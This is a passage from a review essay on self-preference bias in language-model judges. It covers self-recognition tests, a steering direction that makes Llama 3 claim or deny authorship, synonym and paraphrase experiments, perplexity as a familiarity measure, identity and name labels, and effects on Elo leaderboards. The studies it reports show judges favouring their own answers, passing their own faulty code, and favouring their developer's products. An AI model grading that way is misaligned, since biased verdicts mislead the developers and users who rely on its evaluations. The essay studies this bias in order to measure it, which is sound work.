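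*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts Davidson and colleagues' finding with a 2024 study by Laine and colleagues, in which some models recognised their own continuations of a text clearly more often than chance. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) adds that success in that study varied with the wording of the prompt. The ranking of models also varies between tests. In a 2023 test with short fables, which Panickssery and colleagues cite, GPT-3.5 was better at recognising its own writing than GPT-4, whose accuracy was below 50%.

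*Know Thyself?* (2025) reports that ten newer models were clearly poor at recognising their own text. In one task, each model read a text and said whether it had written it. If a tenth of the texts were its own, a model that always said "no" would be right 90% of the time, but most of the models did worse than that. They rarely claimed any text as their own, and their accuracy fell further as the texts got longer. In the other task, the models had to name which of the ten had written a text, and their accuracy was close to chance.

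These models may recognise their own text even when their answers don't show it. GPT-4 also denied writing nearly every summary when Panickssery and colleagues showed it one at a time, but the probabilities it gave its answers still distinguished its own summaries from others. A company might, for instance, train its assistant to be careful about claiming authorship, and a yes-or-no test would then measure that training. But a judge that can't identify which of ten candidates wrote a text is unlikely to be consciously favouring itself, if a language model can do so at all.

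Pombal and colleagues asked nine open-weight judges whether they had written each output, then split each judge's own outputs by its answer. On the LiveCodeBench programming tests, judges were 1.88 times as likely to pass a failure when they recognised the program as their own as when an unrelated model had written it. The ratio was lower for their own programs that they did not recognise.

This fits the recognition hypothesis, but Davidson and colleagues' finding suggests another explanation. If judges claim to have written the work they think is good, they will claim the programs whose bugs they have missed. Missing a bug would then cause both the claim of authorship and the undeserved pass.

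None of these tests covers GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the largest bias in the medical study by Ansari and colleagues.

### A direction for "I wrote this" in Llama 3

Tools for inspecting a model's workings arrived sooner than Panickssery and colleagues expected. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, used them on a small chat model. (This is Nina Panickssery. The author of the summary study is Arjun Panickssery.)

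In behavioural tests, Llama 3 8B could tell its own text from human text in all four of the researchers' collections, and from other models' text in most of them. However, its texts were often longer than the rest. When they cut all texts to the same length, the model could still tell its own from human ones, but it lost most or all of its ability to tell its own from those of other chat models.

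This matters for the recognition hypothesis because judges usually compare the outputs of two chat models. If Llama 3 8B favoured its own answer over a GPT-4 answer of the same length, recognition could hardly be the reason.

Length may still be a genuine clue. The base version of the model, which has had no training as an assistant, also responded to the difference in length between its own texts and human ones, but it wrongly took the longer text to be someone else's. The chat version guessed correctly. Ackerman and Panickssery think its training as an assistant had taught it what its own answers look like. When shown one text at a time, the chat version was right 52% to 66% of the time, depending on the collection, and the base version was never far from 50%.

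The researchers then examined the model's internal representations. A language model processes text in layers, each of which represents every token as a long list of numbers. The researchers took 290 pairs of texts, one by the model and one by a person, for which the model had correctly identified the author of each text. They averaged the numbers for each kind of text and subtracted the human average from the model average. This gave them a direction in the model's internal space from "someone else wrote this" towards "I wrote this".

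Adding this direction to the model's internal numbers while it answered made it claim to have written almost any text, and subtracting the direction made the model deny authorship just as reliably. In one example, when asked who had written a newspaper passage about election lawsuits, the model normally guessed a journalist at an outlet such as the New York Times. With the direction added, it replied, "I think that I wrote this!"

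Removing the direction cut the model's claims of authorship from about 50% to under 30%, so the model apparently uses it normally when answering. Adding the direction only to the text under discussion, not to the model's answer, changed which of two texts the model identified as its own.

These experiments show that Llama 3 has something like a concept of its own authorship, and that one can change it. But Ackerman and Panickssery asked the model only who wrote a text and never which text was better, so they did not test whether the concept affects a judge's verdicts. (Other researchers have since steered self-preference itself, as a possible remedy.)

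It is also unclear how specific the direction is to the model's own writing. The texts that matched it best were cheerful and conversational, and those that matched it least were unpleasant or highly technical. This seems to describe how chat assistants write in general. A judge that relied on the direction would favour text from any friendly assistant, including a rival company's.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* suggests a different mechanism. Its experiments indicate that a model can check words in its own reply against traces of what it had intended to write, and so notice when someone else has inserted them. This might explain self-recognition within one conversation, but it seems less likely to help a judge, which usually reads the answer in a new request, where no trace of the earlier intention remains.

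### Replacing two words

Another approach is to change the text instead of the model. If a judge favours its own answer because it recognises the style, disguising the style should weaken the preference. Mahbub and Feng (2025) tested this in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* using QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages of roughly 4,200 words. Each model answered with a letter and a short explanation. The study focused on harmful self-preference, where the judge had chosen the wrong letter and its rival the right one.

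In these cases, judges usually preferred the answer they also claimed to have written, with a correlation of 0.63. Mahbub and Feng take this as support for the recognition hypothesis, but a judge that still believed its own wrong letter was correct would also pick the same answer when asked which was better and which it had written.

The experiment is better evidence. Mahbub and Feng had another model, Llama 3.3 70B, replace two words of the judge's explanation with synonyms. Judges then chose their own wrong answers less often and were less accurate at recognising them. The table gives the results for four of the newer models. The recognition figures cover all the judge's answers, while the last two columns cover only cases where its answer was wrong.

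| Judge | Recognised its own answer | After the swap | Rejected its own wrong answer | After the swap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Small 24B | 8.3% | 7.1% | 26.8% | 33.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 67.0% | 65.9% | 28.8% | 32.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 76.2% | 72.9% | 28.3% | 31.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 46.2% | 42.8% | 60.6% | 63.9% |

The altered answers might also have lost votes because the new words made them worse. To check, Mahbub and Feng showed the same altered answers to judges that had written neither of the answers being compared, and those judges' verdicts changed much less. Thirty human annotators made 2,500 comparisons between original and altered answers and found no difference in quality.

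So the wording affects a judge's choice, and the effect is larger for the judge that wrote it. It is less clear from the table whether recognition is the cause. Mistral Small recognised its own answers only 8% of the time and GPT-OSS 76%, yet both chose their own wrong answers in more than 70% of cases. Mistral also gained the most from the synonyms, 6.7 points, although its recognition fell by only 1.2. If self-preference depended on recognition, Mistral should have gained almost nothing, because it had so little recognition to lose.

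(An 8% success rate on a choice between two answers is odd in itself. Either Mistral usually claimed its rival's answer, or it changed its reply when the order changed and Mahbub and Feng counted that as a failure.)

A second experiment, on Python programs, has the same problem. Mahbub and Feng had a model rewrite the judge's faulty programs in a different coding style without changing what they did. Before the rewrite, Llama 3.3 70B correctly preferred GPT-3.5's working program to its own faulty one in 22.7% of cases, and afterwards it did so in 54.5%. It recognised its own programs about as often as before (14.3% of the time, up from 13.6%). Judging by the percentages, there were probably only about 22 cases, so the size of the jump is uncertain, but a change in recognition doesn't seem to have caused it.

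### Rewriting the rival in the judge's style

Replacing two words with synonyms leaves most of the judge's style in place. To remove the difference in style altogether, Mahbub and Feng had the judge paraphrase its rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own words. Self-preference rose, though they had expected it to fall further, and the judge became more accurate at identifying which answer was originally its own.

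Mahbub and Feng's explanation is that the judge now had only the content to go on, and chose the answer it agreed with. They conclude that disguising text cannot completely remove self-preference, because that would require a judge to ignore its own beliefs about what is correct.

Agreement explains why the preference persisted after the paraphrase, but not why it grew. If the judge's style had been helping its own answer, giving the rival's answer the same style should have narrowed the gap. Perhaps the paraphrase weakened the rival's argument. A judge may restate an argument poorly if it rates that argument as wrong, much as people tend to give weak summaries of views they reject.

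Mahbub and Feng also tested style against belief. They paired the judge's chosen letter with the rival's explanation, and the rival's letter, which was correct, with the judge's explanation. The three larger models (Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3) became more likely to choose the correct letter when their own explanation came with it, while the two small ones (Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B) became less likely to.

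They interpret this as strong models favouring their own writing even when it contradicts their original choice. But strong models also write better explanations. A fair judge that followed the better argument would produce the same pattern, moving towards the correct answer when a strong model argued for it and away from it when a weak model did.

### Preference for familiar wording

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed the simpler explanation that judges reward familiar text, whoever wrote it, and that a model's own text is usually the most familiar to it.

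They measure familiarity by perplexity. As a model reads a text, it gives every possible next token a probability. If the tokens that actually follow have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the perplexity of the text is

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose a text begins "Yesterday it", and the model gives "rained" a probability of 1/2, then "all" 1/4, then "day" 1/8. The product is 1/64, and the perplexity of these three words is the cube root of 64, which is 4. This means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. If the third word is "afternoon" instead of "day", and the model gives it a probability of 1/64, the product is 1/512 and the perplexity doubles to 8.

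A model writes by choosing words to which it gives a high probability, so its own text tends to have low perplexity for that model. A judge that favours low-perplexity text could therefore prefer its own answers without recognising them.

Wataoka and colleagues first measured self-preference with human votes on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. Their measure is

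bias = P(judge picks its own answer | people preferred it) − P(judge picks the other answer | people preferred that one)

GPT-4 agreed with people in 1,852 of 1,960 cases (94.5%) when they preferred its answer, but in only 118 of 278 (42.5%) when they preferred the other answer. The difference between these rates gives a bias of 0.52, the highest of the eight judges. Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B, two early open models, also had a clear bias towards their own answers, while three others slightly underrated theirs.

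The 0.52 probably overstates GPT-4's bias, because people make mistakes and GPT-4 was much better than most of its opponents. Suppose GPT-4's answer is better in 950 of 1,000 comparisons, and people choose the wrong answer 10% of the time. They would prefer the other answer 140 times, 45 times correctly and 95 times by mistake. A perfect judge would agree with them in only 45 of those 140 comparisons, or 32%, but in 99% of the comparisons where they preferred GPT-4's answer. Its measured bias would be the difference, 0.67, which is higher than GPT-4's even though the judge has no self-preference.

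These assumptions are plausible. Two people who each err 10% of the time would agree in 82% of cases, and two human voters on MT-Bench agreed in 81%. But real mistakes are more likely when the answers are close, so the example can't show how much of the 0.52 is an artefact.

To test this explanation, Wataoka and colleagues sorted pairs of answers by the difference in their perplexity and counted how often each judge preferred the first answer. Four of the six judges whose probabilities they could see favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. The exceptions were Dolly and StableLM, two weak early models. People also favoured low-perplexity answers a little, probably because clear and fluent answers are easier to predict.

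They then split the pairs into those that contained the judge's own answer and those that did not. For the same four judges, the results were nearly identical in both groups. Familiar answers did better than unfamiliar ones, whether or not the judge had written them.

The explanation could not be tested on GPT-4, the judge with the strongest bias, because OpenAI did not provide the probabilities needed to calculate perplexity. Wataoka and colleagues added Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, which also favoured familiar text more than people did. But the Arena data contained no human votes on those models' answers, so the researchers could not check whether authorship made a further difference.

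In the GPT-4 examples examined, self-preference seems to come more from a policy shared by writer and judge than from familiar words. One user asked for a list of "the blue items". GPT-4 explained that it couldn't see physical objects and then listed some commonly blue things, while GPT-3.5 just gave a list. The human voter and GPT-3.5 preferred the plain list, and GPT-4 preferred its own answer. A model that has learned to state such limits may well judge other models' answers by whether they state them too.

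### Telling familiarity from recognition

Familiarity and recognition are hard to separate because they usually occur together. The synonym experiment fits both explanations. Swapping "day" for "afternoon" makes a text harder to recognise, but it also raises the text's perplexity for the judge that wrote it. The swap would matter less to other judges, which were never especially familiar with the original wording, as Mahbub and Feng found. Familiarity also explains the Mistral Small result more easily, since a judge can find a text familiar without recognising it.

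Recognising a text as its own and finding the wording familiar do seem to be different things inside a model. Ackerman and Panickssery found that Llama 3 8B's own texts nearly always had a lower perplexity than human ones in one collection, and usually did in the others. The model would mostly have identified its own work better if it had used this difference, but the correlation between perplexity and its claims of authorship never exceeded 0.16. So a judge could respond to familiar wording without recognising it as its own.

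If familiarity fully explains self-preference, a judge should treat its own text and another model's equally familiar text alike. The four judges that Wataoka and colleagues tested did so. Pombal and colleagues ran a similar check on judges from 2025, using only the quarter of outputs with the lowest perplexity for each judge. On the HealthBench medical criteria, the judges passed their own failures 1.03 times as often as those of unrelated models, which is nearly equal treatment. On LiveCodeBench the ratio was 1.48, so familiar wording doesn't fully explain self-preference on code.

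A band containing a quarter of all outputs is wide, and the judge's own outputs are probably still the most familiar ones in it, so even the 1.48 may partly reflect familiarity. *Who Judges Matters* avoids bands by including in its statistical model the probability that the judge assigns to an answer's tokens. It found that familiar wording accounted for part of the family preference.

The opposite test would use text that is the judge's own but unfamiliar. A researcher could ask a model to write a summary in the style of an eighteenth-century letter and later have the model judge it. If the model recognised the summary and favoured it despite the strange wording, familiarity could not explain the preference.

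One could also change the judge's attribution of authorship without changing the text. The text's perplexity would stay the same, so any change in the verdict would have to come from the attribution. Name labels are a crude way to do this. A more direct way would be to add Ackerman and Panickssery's direction to the model's activations while it judges quality, but this would need care because the direction also seems to carry the general manner of a chat assistant.

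Neither explanation predicts Mahbub and Feng's paraphrasing result. Once the judge has rewritten its rival's answer, both texts have the judge's style and familiar wording, so self-preference should have fallen under either explanation. It rose instead, which suggests that on questions with a right answer, whether an answer matches the judge's own matters more than how it is worded. Familiar wording could easily matter more on news summaries or medical advice, where two good answers may differ mainly in style and emphasis.

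### Judges with different characters

Companies now train their assistants to have a particular character, meaning a set of values and habits such as being warm or blunt. A judge can therefore resemble a text's author in character as well. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) had language models with different trained characters score the same stories.

A judge's character changed the scores it gave to identical stories, but judges only slightly favoured stories by models that shared their character or model family. Character therefore mostly affected a judge's scores regardless of who wrote the story. For example, a stern judge might mark down every sentimental story, including one by another stern model.

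Garg is interested in using models to supervise other models. Earlier work that he cites found that a model predicts its own behaviour better than another model can, even one trained on the same data. That would make a closely related model the natural choice of supervisor, but it might also share the other model's blind spots. In Garg's test, judges from the same family as the model that wrote the text were no better than other judges at identifying that model's character, so recognising it is unlikely to explain even the slight preference they showed.

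## What happens when the judge is told who wrote the text

The simplest way to change a judge's belief about who wrote a text is to label the text with an author. This works best if the judge can't guess the author from the style, so in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, the judges rated models' choices instead of their writing.

### Selections from a fixed list

Ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, received the same list of 200 story elements, each a ready-made sentence describing an event, character, setting or style. Every model picked the 20 elements it considered most useful for a single story, and did this 30 times. The models wrote no stories, so wording could not reveal which model had made a selection.

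The models tended to select different elements. A simple program that compared each selection with the five most similar ones identified the right model 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. A judge could therefore have favoured its own selections because they contained the elements it tends to select.

Each model then rated all 300 selections three times, without labels, on a scale from 1 to 7. The criteria were originality, coherence, depth and whether the story would be worth telling. Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points higher than other models', while Qwen3.6-35B rated its own 0.90 points lower.

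The researchers estimated a self-preference of +0.18 points in a regression that adjusted for the judges' harshness and the quality of the selections. The estimate fell to +0.003 (95% confidence interval −0.05 to +0.06) when they excluded Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which gave nearly every selection one of two adjacent scores.

The regression can find self-preference even in a judge that rates its own selections much like the rest, as both of those judges did. Suppose a judge gives everything 5.5, and the other judges rate its selections a point below average. The regression predicts that the judge will give its own selections 4.5, so the extra point counts as self-preference, even though the judge has only failed to notice that they are worse.

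The +0.003 is an average, so individual judges may still have been biased. In a version that kept all ten judges and let the bias differ between them, the average bias was again not significant, but the individual biases had a standard deviation of 0.41 to 0.63 points, depending on the criterion. If biases are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, about one judge in six overrates its own selections by more than half a point.

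### True and false labels

In the second experiment, each judge saw one selection at a time, labeled either as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model". The labels did not name any model, and half of them were false. For each judge, the researchers used 40 pairs of selections, one its own and one another model's, that the judge had scored nearly the same without labels.

Each selection appeared with both labels. This is called a 2×2 design because it combines two true sources with two labels, and it gives four average scores:

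| True source | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The judge itself | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

Scores differ by about 0.43 points across a row, where only the label changes, and hardly at all down a column, where only the true source changes. The label had the same effect whether it was true or false.

The experiment found almost no effect of the true source, but it could not have detected one, because the researchers had matched the pairs on the judge's own earlier scores. If a judge overrated its own selections by half a point, they would have been paired with selections that were half a point better, and the two would have kept getting equal scores. The experiment does show that labels matter.

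A gap of 0.43 could mean that judges raise the scores of work labelled as their own, lower the scores of other work, or both. To find out which, the researchers compared the labelled scores with each judge's earlier scores for unlabelled selections.

| Judge | Own minus others', no labels | Change with "own" label | Change with "another model" label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K2.6 | +1.09 | +0.15 | −0.39 |
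| GPT-5.5 | +0.86 | −0.02 | −0.34 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.52 | +0.44 | +0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.51 | +0.28 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.24 | +0.18 | −0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.21 | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.04 | −0.19 | −0.38 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −0.08 | +0.08 | −0.27 |
| Grok 4.3 | −0.67 | +0.13 | −0.20 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | −0.90 | +0.13 | −0.52 |

Six of the ten judges raised the scores of work labelled as their own and lowered the scores of work labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did only the first, and GPT-5.5 did only the second. Averaged over all ten judges, the "own" label added about 0.15 points and the "other" label subtracted about 0.28, so the penalty for other models made up roughly two-thirds of the effect.

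The penalty probably doesn't reflect a general bias against machine-written text. In a 2025 study by Marioriyad and colleagues, which the paper cites, judges most preferred text credited to a person, followed by text credited to a language model and then text of unknown origin.

Every judge scored selections higher when they were labelled as its own than when they carried the other label. The gap was widest for Qwen3.6-35B, which had rated its own selections well below the rest without labels. A judge's scores for its own unlabelled work are evidently a poor guide to how it will score work labelled as its own.

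The researchers repeated the labelling experiment with 90 research proposals written by the same ten models, after Claude Haiku 4.5 had rewritten them all in one style. The "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points on a 1-to-10 scale. As a share of the scale, that is less than a third of the effect on story selections. The label also raised the scores for novelty and excitement, but it lowered the score for feasibility by 0.12, which simple self-preference should have raised too.

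In practice, judge models seldom get answers labelled "your own selection". The closest common case is probably a model asked to criticise and improve its own draft, where the instructions often make clear who wrote it.

### Reputation of model names

A label that names a real model adds another possible influence, because the judge's training data may have biased it for or against that model. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each write a blog post of about 200 words for each of ten titles. The three models then judged all 30 posts with no names, with the true names and with two sets of false names. They chose the best post for each title and rated every post for coherence, informativeness and conciseness.

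The table shows how often each judge chose its own post as the best. With three posts to choose from, a judge with no preference would choose its own 33% of the time.

| Judge | No names | True names | False names |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT-4o | 50% | 45% | 26% when labelled Gemini |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47% | 60% | 54% when labelled ChatGPT, 18% when labelled Gemini |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45% | 11% | 51% when labelled Claude |

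Gemini chose its own posts nearly half the time when they were unlabelled, and almost never when they carried its name. When the same posts carried Claude's name, Gemini chose them more often than before. ChatGPT and Claude also chose posts less often when they were labelled as Gemini's.

All three judges tended to favour Claude's name and mark down Gemini's, which is an effect of reputation. Self-preference would have led each judge to favour its own name. Claude's result looks like self-preference only because its own name was the popular one. Showing the true names raised Claude's votes for its own posts by 13 points, but it also raised ChatGPT's votes for Claude's posts by 11.

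In Saraf and colleagues' study, Claude gave 54% of its votes to its own posts when they carried ChatGPT's name, so it cannot have given most of its votes to the posts that carried its own name. This contradicts their statement at one point in the paper that the judges favoured whatever they believed to be their own work.

The ratings moved by at most 12 percentage points, compared with up to 50 for the votes. Choosing a winner exaggerates small differences, since a post that drops from slightly better to slightly worse can lose every vote. The study is small, with ten titles and no confidence intervals, and reputations may change as companies release new models. I would trust the general pattern more than any single percentage.

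Reputation also makes it harder to interpret the 2024 experiment with swapped names, in which GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred BBC summaries labeled with their own names. The anonymous labels on the story selections avoid this problem, because "your own selection" doesn't name a model whose reputation could influence the judge.

### Good words and bad words

Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, used a method from psychology. They gave a model two names, such as GPT and Gemini, and a list of sixteen words, half good ("love", "peace", "smart") and half bad ("hate", "war", "dumb"). The model had to put one of the names after each word. An answer counted as self-preferring if it paired the model's own name with a good word or the rival's name with a bad one, so a neutral model would average 50% self-preferring answers.

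In the public chat products, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 all favoured themselves in 87% to 98% of their answers. Lehr and colleagues also report Cohen's d, which is the distance from 50% divided by how much the results vary between runs. It ranged from 1.1 to 5.2, where 0.8 is conventionally considered a large effect.

Cohen's d can mislead here because a language model may give almost the same answer every time, which inflates d. In a later experiment, d reached 37.5 simply because GPT-4o's answers hardly varied over 240 runs. The percentages are easier to interpret.

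Gemini 2.5 Flash was also one of Saraf and colleagues' judges. It paired its own name with good words, yet as a judge it rejected blog posts that carried that name. A model's word associations therefore do not reliably predict its verdicts.

### Chat products and programming interfaces

When Lehr and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-4o through the API, which developers and most researchers use, the preference disappeared. GPT-4o favoured its own name over Claude's in 51% of answers and over Gemini's in 53%.

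The reason seems to be that GPT-4o could no longer identify itself correctly. Chat products add hidden instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's message. ChatGPT's apparently begins, "You are ChatGPT, a large language model trained by OpenAI," but the programming interface adds no such line. When asked through that interface which version of Claude it was, GPT-4o usually replied that it was based on Claude 2.0. In ChatGPT, it corrected the false assumption that it was Claude.

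The researchers gave a model an identity by adding one line to the system prompt, which either correctly identified the model or told it that it was the rival. They also invented a model called Kingo, made by a fictional company called Ramp AI. The table shows how often the answers favoured the model's true name.

| Model and rival | Told the truth | Told it was the rival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 94.3% | 0.2% |
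| GPT-4o and Claude | 91.2% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4o and Kingo | 92.3% | 0.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT | 98.9% | 55.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude | 89.5% | 11.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Kingo | 91.5% | 5.5% |

The preference followed the assigned identity in every case but one, where it roughly disappeared. The Kingo result is the best evidence that reputation is not the cause, since no model can have learned anything good about Kingo in training. Lehr and colleagues found similar effects in Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral models.

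Mentioning a name alone did not have the same effect. When the line read "You are not ChatGPT", the models often favoured the rival more strongly. Without an assigned identity, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash paired words such as "me" and "myself" with positive words.

The size of these effects is harder to trust because the task pushes a model to favour one name throughout a run. In the test that found no preference between GPT and Claude, GPT-4o favoured its own name in 120 runs and Claude's in 118, but within most runs it gave nearly all the good words to one name. Once a model has put GPT after "pleasant" and Gemini after "hate", it mostly keeps to that pattern for the rest of the list. A slight preference at the start could therefore be enough to turn 50% into 95%.

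A model might also be acting out the role it was given. Lehr and colleagues reject this explanation because adding an instruction to be neutral and unbiased barely changed the results. But the task prompt included "Please do not answer randomly", so it's unclear what a neutral model should have done. In 16 of 96 runs against Gemini, the researchers discarded Claude Sonnet 4's answers as indirect refusals. The model had usually given all sixteen words to itself, including the bad ones, to avoid attaching bad words to a competitor.

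Lehr and colleagues call the effect self-love but say it doesn't imply a sense of self, sentience or free will. A simpler explanation is that these models learned from human writing, in which people mostly speak well of themselves, and that a line beginning "You are" determines whose point of view the model writes from.

### Why names did not strengthen the medical result

In the study of medical answers, showing the models' names slightly weakened self-preference. A name can only trigger self-preference if the judge knows that the name is its own. A judge that reads "Your own selection" knows the choice was its own, but a judge that sees a model's name may not. The medical study's prompt cast each judge as an expert US physician, and Ansari and colleagues describe no step that told a judge which model it was.

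This may be only part of the answer, because newer models are better at identifying themselves. Four reasoning models that Lehr and colleagues tested through the API nearly always named the right model family, but none gave its exact model name. GPT-5.6 Sol may therefore have been able to identify itself as a GPT model, but not to tell whether it was Sol or Terra, which were both among the eight candidates.

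Answer Rank Bias cancels out any preference that all the judges share, whether for long answers or for a respected name. If the judges all favored respected names, showing the names could have changed the medical rankings a good deal without affecting this measure.

Reputation might even explain the slight fall in self-preference. Of the eight judges, only Claude Opus 5 had a drop that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. It already ranked its own answers first almost every time, so attaching a respected name could hardly raise them further in its ranking. The other judges still had room to rank those answers higher, which would shrink the difference between their rankings and its own. The published results don't include the separate ranks needed to check this.

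The judges also had much more information to assess in the medical study. A list of twenty story elements gives little reason to choose a 4 over a 5, so a label can easily change the score. A full medical answer contains advice that a judge can evaluate, and the bias was already large without labels. The smaller label effect on research proposals fits this explanation. A direct test would show judges the same medical answers labeled "your own answer" or "another model's answer", with some of the labels false.

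### Favouring the developer's products

In the word task, the preference also extended to companies. GPT-4o favoured OpenAI over Google in 98% of its answers when told that it was ChatGPT, but in only 10% when told that it was Gemini.

When models compared chief executives, fame seems to have mattered more than the model's identity. GPT-4o preferred Google's Sundar Pichai to OpenAI's Sam Altman even under its own identity as ChatGPT, though less strongly than when it was told it was Gemini. Gemini 2.0 Flash preferred Pichai about 95% of the time under either identity.

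Pairing names with words is very different from recommending a product, so Lehr and colleagues asked the two models for advice on three business decisions: whether to hire a candidate who praised one AI model and dismissed another, whether to adopt security software built on one model instead of a rival, and whether a hospital's chatbot built on one of them would be safe. The descriptions were otherwise the same, and the models answered on seven-point scales.

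The models favoured the option that matched their assigned identity in 65.6% of matchups, where 50% would mean no preference. This figure combines true and false identities. Averaging the published results separately gives 59.5% when the models were told their true identity and 71.7% when they were told they were the rival. The false identities help show that identity has an effect, but a company's own chat product normally gives its model the true one.

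The two models also behaved differently under their true identities. GPT-4o rated the GPT-based product higher in all four product comparisons, by 0.12 to 0.25 points. Gemini 2.0 Flash did not clearly favour the Gemini-based product in any of them, and rated the Claude-based hospital chatbot 0.14 points safer than the Gemini-based one. Across its six comparisons, including those about job candidates, Gemini favoured the matching option 50.2% of the time.

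There is evidence that one model, GPT-4o, slightly favoured products built on its developer's technology, but this doesn't show that OpenAI trained it to promote them. A model trained to do that should keep recommending OpenAI's products under another name, whereas GPT-4o reversed its preference as soon as it was told, in one line, that it was Gemini. The experiments also can't show how a newer model would behave, or whether a preference of a quarter of a point would remain if one product were clearly better.

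Whether the preference comes from training or from the system prompt may matter little to users, because the chat product's system prompt always names the model. But a researcher who tests the same model through the API without that line could find no bias.

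## Effects on leaderboards, comparisons between rivals and hiring

Self-preference always favors the judge's own model, so adding more comparisons to a leaderboard doesn't reduce the bias and only makes a wrong ranking look more certain. Random judging mistakes do little harm because they mostly cancel over thousands of comparisons.

### From win rates to Elo points

Many leaderboards convert pairwise verdicts into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the gap between two players' ratings gives their expected share of wins. If p is the share of comparisons that a model wins against a rival, its lead over that rival is

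lead = 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

Two equally good models should each win 50% of the time, so neither should have an Elo lead. If the judge favours one and records a 60% win rate for it, that model leads by 400 × log₁₀(1.5), or about 70 points. An error of that size is realistic, since in 2023 GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people gave it. A recorded win rate of 55% would give a lead of about 35 points, and 52% would give about 14.

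Ten percentage points are worth more when the models are unequal. Going from 80% to 90% adds 141 points. But a judge's bias also moves the win rate less when one answer is clearly better, as the S-curve from Chen, Wang and colleagues' study implies. If that curve is the logistic function, which Elo ratings assume, the two effects cancel exactly. A bias of b then adds

(400 / ln 10) × b ≈ 174 × b

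points to the judge's own rating, whoever the opponent is. In the earlier example with a bias of 0.5, the rises of 12 and 2 percentage points are both worth 87 Elo points.

The figures in *Who Judges Matters* fit this pattern if we treat a model family's share of support as its win rate. The Qwen and Yi judges each gave their own family 7.6 percentage points of extra support, which would raise Qwen, the strongest family, by about 54 Elo points and Yi, the weakest, by about 53.

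### When the order changes

Suppose an unbiased judge would rate five models at 1200, 1220, 1240, 1260 and 1280, but the lowest-rated model is the only judge. If self-preference adds 70 points to its own rating, it rises to 1270 and moves from fifth place to second. If the unbiased ratings had been 100 points apart, it would have stayed fifth.

The medical rankings by Ansari and colleagues show how much can depend on the choice of a single judge. The outside judges ranked Claude Opus 5 first, with an average rank of 2.0, and GPT-5.6 Terra second, with 3.7. If Terra had been the only judge, it would have come first, because it gave its own answers an average rank of 1.4. Two answers can't share a place, so any two models' average ranks must add up to at least 3, and no other model could have averaged better than 1.6. By the same reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol, which the outside judges ranked fifth,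 would have come first or second if it had been the only judge.

Claude Opus 5 would also have ranked itself first, but the outside judges ranked it first too, so its bias could not have changed the winner. A wide lead can also keep bias from changing the winner, as it did for GPT-5 on HealthBench.

Adding judges reduces the error from self-preference. If one judge in a panel of twelve gives itself 60% of the wins against an equally good rival and the other eleven give it 50%, its combined win rate is 50.8%, a lead of only 6 Elo points. If neither the judge nor a related model is in the contest, self-preference can't affect the ranking, although the judge may still favour a contestant trained on its outputs.

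### Which models do the grading

Several of the best-known benchmarks for open-ended answers have used a single OpenAI model as the judge while also evaluating OpenAI models. MT-Bench, AlpacaEval 2.0 and the first version of Arena-Hard all used versions of GPT-4. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) uses GPT-4.1 as its standard grader. In *JudgeArena*, Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026) write that most benchmarks with a model as judge still hard-code one particular closed model.

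Arena-Hard compares each model's answers to 500 user requests with those of a fixed opponent, an early version of GPT-4. In Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* data for 72 models, OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview ranked first and second. Both were strong models for their time, so their ranking alone doesn't show favouritism. The judge also ranked four models from other developers above GPT-4 Turbo. But third to tenth place spanned only five points on a 100-point scale, so even a small bias could have changed the order of those models.

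When every model is compared with the same opponent, and that opponent's answers are in OpenAI's style, a Claude model will lose some comparisons it should have won if the judge favours that style. The bias would not inflate the scores of OpenAI's models, because both answers benefit equally, but those models would still rank too high because Claude's scores are too low.

Arena-Hard's makers checked their benchmark against human votes. In LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), the rankings of 20 models by Arena-Hard and by human voters had a Spearman correlation of 0.941, where 1 means the same order. MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0 both managed about 0.91. These are high correlations, but they leave plenty of room for a bias towards one developer. The formula is

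ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n³ − n)

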